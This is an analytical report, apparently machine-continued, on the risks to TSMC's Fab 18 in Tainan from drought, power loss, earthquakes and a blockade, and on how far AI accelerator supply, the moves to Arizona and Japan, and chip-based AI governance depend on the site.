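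TSMC's latest sustainability report leaves the 60% target out of its 2030 water goals, which instead include a "Water Positive" rate of more than 65%. This rate compares the water TSMC replaces or returns to nature with the water it uses. In 2025 it was 21%, and about five of those percentage points came from eight million cubic metres of groundwater that TSMC's Japanese subsidiary restored in Kumamoto. That groundwater would not help Fab 18 in a drought, so TSMC can make progress towards the new goal without making Tainan any less dependent on its reservoirs.

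### Electricity and gas

TSMC does not publish Fab 18's electricity use either, but we can estimate it roughly from the company's total, which was about 28,800 GWh in 2025, an average of 3.3 gigawatts. At the planned rate, Fab 18 would have about 16% of TSMC's wafer capacity. If its wafers took only an average amount of electricity to make, it would use about 500 megawatts. The real figure is probably much higher, because 5nm and 3nm wafers go through more steps than most and EUV scanners use a lot of electricity.

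Even a momentary voltage drop can interrupt production. If pumps and motors switch off for a fraction of a second, vacuum chambers can lose their vacuum and robots can stop with wafers halfway between machines. A voltage drop can also affect the scrubbers that treat exhaust. Some of TSMC's scrubbers have to stay at 700 to 1,000°C to break down process gases, and a machine cannot safely keep running if its scrubber has gone cold. Engineers then have to restore and check each affected machine, so a brief disturbance can lead to hours or days of lost production.

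The 1999 earthquake in central Taiwan showed that unstable power could be as costly as the shaking, according to Tom's Hardware, and TSMC now has emergency power systems throughout its fabs. These systems can protect critical equipment and give staff time to shut down safely, but they are unlikely to replace hundreds of megawatts from the grid for weeks. TSMC acknowledged in its annual report for 2025 that problems with its electricity supply had interrupted operations.

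A disruption to fuel imports could cause a longer electricity shortage. Gas plants generate more than 40% of Taiwan's electricity, and almost all their gas arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is hard to store in large quantities. Qatar was one of the main suppliers before the 2026 war in the Middle East put shipments from the Gulf at risk. A blockade of Taiwan would threaten cargoes from every supplier.

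On 16 April 2026, Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, told analysts that the government had secured enough LNG through at least May and was looking for more in other regions. He expected no near-term disruption. TSMC also had stocks of helium and hydrogen and several suppliers of each. Fabs use helium to cool wafers during processing and hydrogen to keep the mirrors in EUV scanners clean. Huang expected the prices of some chemicals and gases to rise.

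Sales figures suggest that no long stoppage followed. Companies in the Tainan park had sales of NT$2.34 trillion from January to August, up 33.5% from a year earlier, according to official figures cited by 黃. A shutdown of several weeks at the park's largest manufacturer would probably have shown up in that total, though a short interruption or higher gas prices might not. This is reassuring about a disruption in one region, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a longer loss of imports.

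TSMC's use of renewable power has grown more slowly in Taiwan than across the company as a whole. In 2022 the company said that Fab 18 would use 20% renewable electricity once volume production began. In 2025 the share was 20.1% for all of TSMC but only 11.4% at its Taiwan fabs, because its overseas sites count as fully renewable. TSMC may have kept its promise by assigning more of its renewable power to Fab 18, but it has published no figure for the site. Wind and solar contracts reduce the need for gas but do not protect the fab from a grid failure, because the power reaches it over the same grid.

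### How long each hazard could stop production

The durations in the table below are estimates, except those for past events. Lost wafers are wafers that TSMC has to scrap, and lost capacity is processing time that it cannot use.

| Hazard | Likely outage | Lost wafers | Lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary voltage drop | Hours to a few days for affected machines | Mainly those in the middle of a step | Small |
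| Earthquake like that of January 2025 | Two to three days | 25,000 to 30,000 at Fab 18, by an outside estimate | A few days |
| Earthquake with wider tool damage | Weeks (deliveries from Fab 14A were 10 to 50 days late in 2016) | Possibly many more than in 2025 | Weeks on affected lines |
| Earthquake that wrecks buildings or many EUV scanners | Months, possibly more than a year; no precedent at Fab 18 | Possibly most of those in process | Very large |
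| Drought | None if trucks and reclaimed water suffice; otherwise months of reduced output | Few, because TSMC can start fewer wafers in advance | Depends on how much water authorities cut |
| LNG shortage | Weeks or months of limited power | Few with planned cuts, many in a sudden blackout | Depends on how much power remains |
| Shortage of helium or other materials | None while stocks last; then until new supplies arrive | Few with enough warning | Large if there is no substitute |

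## How far AI computing depends on this one site

TSMC reports revenue by node but does not publish Fab 18's share of its output. In the second quarter of 2026, 3nm brought in 30% of wafer revenue and 5nm 33%, according to TSMC's July call. In the third quarter, 3nm rose to 33% and 5nm fell to 28%, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Their combined share fell from 63% to 61%, while 2nm, which TSMC makes elsewhere, grew from 3% to 8%.

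Sales did not fall with the share, because TSMC's total revenue rose from US$40.2 billion to US$46.7 billion. Applying the shares to those totals shows 3nm sales rising from about US$12.1 billion to US$15.4 billion and 5nm sales staying at about US$13 billion. These estimates are slightly high because the totals include packaging. Flat 5nm sales are plausible because the node is losing equipment to 3nm.

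Fab 18's share must be lower than 61%, because Arizona also makes N5-family chips and other Taiwanese fabs process some layers of 3nm wafers. In 2020 TSMC planned 20,000 wafers a month for its first Arizona fab, compared with 112,000 for four phases of Fab 18 at the original rate. On those figures, Arizona would make 15% of the N5 family, and Fab 18's share of wafer revenue would fall to about 57%. Arizona's part is probably larger by now, since the conversions have reduced 5nm output in Tainan, so a reasonable guess for Fab 18's share is a little over half.

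AI accelerators depend on the site more than TSMC does. Much of the company's other revenue comes from older nodes, used for chips in cars and household devices, whereas the main Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators of 2026 all use 5nm or 3nm processor dies. The exceptions to this dependence are the N5-family dies made in Arizona, the 2nm compute dies in AMD's MI400, and Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's, which the foundry SMIC manufactures.

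AI computing's dependence on Fab 18 could increase in 2027 even as the site becomes less important to TSMC. Wei said on TSMC's October earnings call that annual 2nm capacity would more than double in 2027. Meanwhile, accelerators are using the 3nm wafers that phone makers give up.

### One site, one city, one island, one company

The best-known figures on chip concentration are for Taiwan or TSMC, not Fab 18. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Davos in January 2026 that 97% of high-end chips come from Taiwan, Hürriyet Daily News reported. He was still using that figure in November, according to 徐 (2026), in *美財長點名台灣！全球97%高階晶片在台製造 示警戰略脆弱性*. The figure is slightly higher than industry estimates, according to a New York Times investigation reposted in World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk*. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips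 that AI needs at about 90% in *All-In on AI*.

*Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives a similar figure, over 90% of the most cutting-edge chips, but for TSMC as a company. That figure includes TSMC's Arizona production, so a new fab there would lower Taiwan's share and leave TSMC's unchanged.

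| Level | What it covers | Share | What would reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Fab 18 | A little over half of TSMC's wafer revenue (rough estimate) | 3nm fabs anywhere else, even in Tainan |
| City | Fab 18, Fab 14, the new 3nm fabs and the 2nm project | No published figure | Fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung |
| Island | All chip and packaging plants in Taiwan | About 90% of advanced AI logic (Stimson Center); 97% of high-end chips (Bessent) | Fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto |
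| Company | TSMC worldwide | Over 90% of the most cutting-edge chips (ABC News) | Samsung and Intel |

An earthquake near Tainan threatens Fab 18 and the city's other fabs, while a blockade threatens the whole island. A fault in TSMC's own systems can disrupt fabs across a wider area than an earthquake there. In August 2018, a computer virus stopped machines at the company's fabs in Tainan, Taichung and Hsinchu within a day.

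### What could replace Fab 18, and when

TSMC plans to start 3nm production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028, according to Evertiq. Wei estimates that a new fab takes one or two years after starting production to reach full output, so Arizona would reach it in late 2028 or 2029 and Kumamoto about a year later. TSMC has not published the capacity of either fab. If each matched the originally planned capacity of one Fab 18 phase, together they would add 56,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the 180,000 that analysts expected TSMC to reach by the end of 2026.

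Accelerator wafers made in Arizona also need packaging, and most CoWoS packaging plants are in Taiwan. TSMC plans to build packaging fabs in Arizona, but until they open, it may have to ship wafers from Phoenix across the Pacific to be made into usable GPUs.

TSMC already makes 2nm chips in volume in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Designers can use these fabs for their next products, but the fabs cannot simply take over Rubin or Trainium3, because a 3nm design would need a new layout for the different transistors used at 2nm. In an emergency TSMC could presumably set up some of its 2nm equipment for 3nm work, but this would reduce 2nm output and probably take months of adjustment. Kaohsiung is also a poor backup against earthquakes, since its fabs are only about 45 km south of Fab 18.

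Moving to another foundry is harder still, because a chip is designed for a particular manufacturing process from the start. The foundry gives its customer a design kit with rules for the width and spacing of lines, electrical models of the transistors, and libraries of small ready-made circuits. Engineers build the chip from those libraries and adjust it until signals arrive everywhere on time. At a new foundry, the transistors have different speeds and the wires have different resistances, so engineers have to redo most of the physical design even if the logical design stays the same.

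The circuits that connect an accelerator to HBM or to other chips are especially slow to move to another manufacturer's process. They are partly analogue, and engineers usually prove them on test chips before using them in a product. The product then needs new masks, months of waiting for the first wafers, corrections, and another round of packaging tests. Moving between processes with the same node name is very little easier, because the processes themselves can differ. Samsung's 3nm process, for example, uses a different transistor structure from TSMC's.

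TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, estimates that moving a chip to another foundry takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and at least one company appears to have moved faster. Qualcomm launched a phone processor on Samsung's 4nm process in late 2021 and a revised version on TSMC's 4nm process about six months later. But Qualcomm must have started the second version long before the first went on sale, and TSMC had the capacity to make it. Five years is therefore probably too long for a company that prepares two versions in parallel, and about right for one that starts from nothing and needs the foundry to build capacity.

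Few accelerator designers have paid in advance for a second version of their chips, but interest is growing. An analyst on the July call said several US companies were talking to Samsung, which has large memory profits to invest, and Intel, which has US government support. Intel is also part of Terafab, a chip complex that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are planning in Texas. *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the first phase involves more than US$16.8 billion, but that SpaceX and Tesla had yet to agree on specific projects, dates and spending.

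Terafab may not reduce the dependence on TSMC. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing using part of the complex, and insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it used there. Musk had already said that his own companies would build and run the complex, and that TSMC would at most sublease some space.

### Arizona and Taiwan compared

In July TSMC added US$100 billion to its Arizona plan, which brought the total to US$265 billion. The current total is disputed. In the Fox Business report *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, Stimson (2026) wrote that Wei announced a further US$100 billion at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December, for a potential total of US$365 billion. The White House used the same total, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). But Focal News, a local outlet, reported in *TSMC Breaks Ground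 on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) that TSMC had confirmed US$265 billion and that President Trump had inflated the figure. The further increase is hard to dismiss because Fox Business attributes it to Wei personally. The accounts may be compatible if, as the word "potential" suggests, US$265 billion is the established plan and the rest is an intention.

Both sums are several times the US$60.5 billion that TSMC gave for Fab 18, but neither has a timetable. Wei told analysts in July that the schedule would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC describes its Taiwanese plans in buildings instead of dollars, which makes them hard to compare with these sums. The closest thing to a common measure is the number of fabs. Wei said in October that TSMC would build five or six abroad, alongside the 13 planned in Taiwan. By that count, about 70% of the new fabs will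 be in Taiwan, where nearly all the existing advanced ones are.

### Whether production should move

US officials of both parties regard the concentration as a security risk. In 2022 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that losing access to Taiwan's chips would cause "a deep and immediate recession". Fortune (2022) compared her warning with a White House estimate that the pandemic chip shortage, which was far milder, had cost the US economy a percentage point in 2021. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls Taiwan the world economy's biggest single point of failure. The case is strong even if an attack is unlikely, because a small yearly chance of a blockade would justify a lot of spending if the loss ran to trillions of dollars and no substitute could be ready for years.

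The Trump administration has used both a trade deal and the threat of tariffs to bring chipmaking to the US. Under the deal, announced on 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies will invest at least US$250 billion in US chipmaking, reportedly including US$100 billion that TSMC had already promised, according to Domino Theory's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was planning a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to US manufacturing (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

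Lutnick's 40% target has had at least two meanings. In January he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States, according to 信報's *指台灣太遠 特朗普政府擲15億美元擴本土先進晶片生產*. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun rejected this in February, and Taiwan called such a shift impossible. In December Lutnick said that when Trump took office, US fabs made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use, and that this share was heading to 40% and then 50% (The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026)).

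The second target is much easier to reconcile with Taiwan's plans. If American buyers take 60% of the world's advanced chips, making 40% of those in the United States would move 24% of world output there and leave Taiwan with up to 76%. That is within the 70 to 80% that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expects the island to have in 2035. Moving 40% of Taiwan's own production would instead cut a 90% share to 54%.

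Taiwanese leaders have a reason beyond jobs and taxes to resist moving advanced chipmaking abroad. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. It refers to the idea that China would hesitate to attack an island whose chips its own factories need, and that other countries would help defend the island for the same reason. Cheng said that Taiwan would keep its most advanced technology at home while letting companies expand abroad. Under officials' version of this policy, called N-2, TSMC may use abroad only processes at least two generations behind its newest. In 2027, 3nm will be one generation behind 2nm, so it will meet that rule only if officials also count A16, the process that follows 2nm.

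Taiwan's chip industry deters China less than it once did. US export controls already deny China most of the best AI chips from Taiwan, so China would lose less of that supply in a war than it would have a decade ago, and its rivals would lose more. The argument that other countries have a stake in Taiwan's defence is still persuasive, but that stake also gives the United States a reason to build a substitute for Taiwan's chip production as quickly as it can. Nobody can test how much the chips contribute to deterrence, since China also has to weigh the military risks and the cost of sanctions.

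TSMC argues that it needs to stay in Taiwan because new nodes have to start close to its research engineers. The two evidently need not be in the same city, because 5nm and 3nm both began in Tainan, some 200 km from the main research centre in Hsinchu. The argument is convincing for 2nm and later nodes, but much less so for 3nm, which will be about five years old when Arizona starts making it. TSMC also has a financial reason to stay, since it expects its overseas fabs to reduce gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years. Even so, it said in January that a significant share of 2nm capacity would be in the United States, with Taiwan still the main base, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

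Some AI governance researchers see a benefit in concentrated chip production. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to oversee than data or algorithms. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, which governments can detect, count and withhold. Because very few companies can make these chips, a government that wants to know how much AI computing power exists, or to keep it from a particular buyer, can start with those companies.

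A foundry is a useful checkpoint only if it knows who its customers are. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a die it had made for the company turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Foundries also lose track of chips after delivery. The Independent reported that in December 2026 US senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about accelerators diverted to China. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that control over computing power can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

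The argument for overseeing AI through chip manufacturers depends on there being few manufacturers, not on Fab 18 or Taiwan. TSMC's customer records would be just as useful to regulators if half its 3nm wafers came from Arizona and Japan. Spreading production across TSMC's sites would therefore reduce the risk from earthquakes and blockades without making oversight harder. If Samsung and Intel succeeded too, oversight would become slightly harder because regulators would have three companies to watch.

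### What a blockade or war would cost

A blockade would probably stop Fab 18 by cutting off its power well before the fab ran out of silicon. For *Lights Out? Wargaming a Chinese Blockade of Taiwan* (2025), Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 war games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, varying how much force each side used and whether the United States intervened. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. They estimated that without deliveries, natural gas would last about ten days, coal seven weeks and oil twenty weeks. Because the island relies heavily on gas for electricity, the government would have to choose between powering fabs and powering households within two weeks. Convoys could bring in fuel, but often with heavy losses. The games modelled ships, fuel and escalation, but not the effect on AI.

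*Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024), by Welch, Leonard, Cousin and colleagues at Bloomberg Economics, is still the most detailed public estimate of the economic cost of a conflict over Taiwan. It models a Chinese invasion that draws in the United States and a blockade that cuts Taiwan off from world trade. Both scenarios include lost chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions or tariffs, and falling financial markets.

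| First-year loss of GDP | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 10.2% | 5% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Missing chips account for the largest part of the global loss, but the model covers the whole economy and does not treat AI chips separately. It also predates much of the AI boom. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, made up 43% of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and 68% in the third quarter of 2026. A new estimate would probably show a larger loss for the United States, where AI investment now supports growth and share prices.

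A war might also disable some of the backup sites. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, which would allow Japanese forces to act (Thornhill, 2026). Kumamoto could then be close to the fighting. Arizona would be safer, but it would still lack Taiwanese packaging, spare parts and visiting engineers.

If chip supply stopped, AI services could keep running for longer than car factories, because data centres can use the accelerators they already have, while every new car needs new chips. Suppose the world's installed AI computing power normally doubles each year, and 5% of it fails annually. With no new supply, the world would have 95% of its starting capacity after one year and 90% after two. That would be about 52% less than it would otherwise have had after one year, and 77% less after two. Existing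 chatbots and agents could continue, with higher prices and longer queues, but companies would have to postpone larger training runs or take computing power away from customers.

By the same rough arithmetic, if nearly all new accelerators depended on Fab 18 and it alone stopped for six months, the world would end the year with about 25% less AI computing power than expected. The effect would be delayed because packaging plants would first use up their stock of wafers. It would also last longer than the outage because a restarted line needs months to finish its first new wafers.
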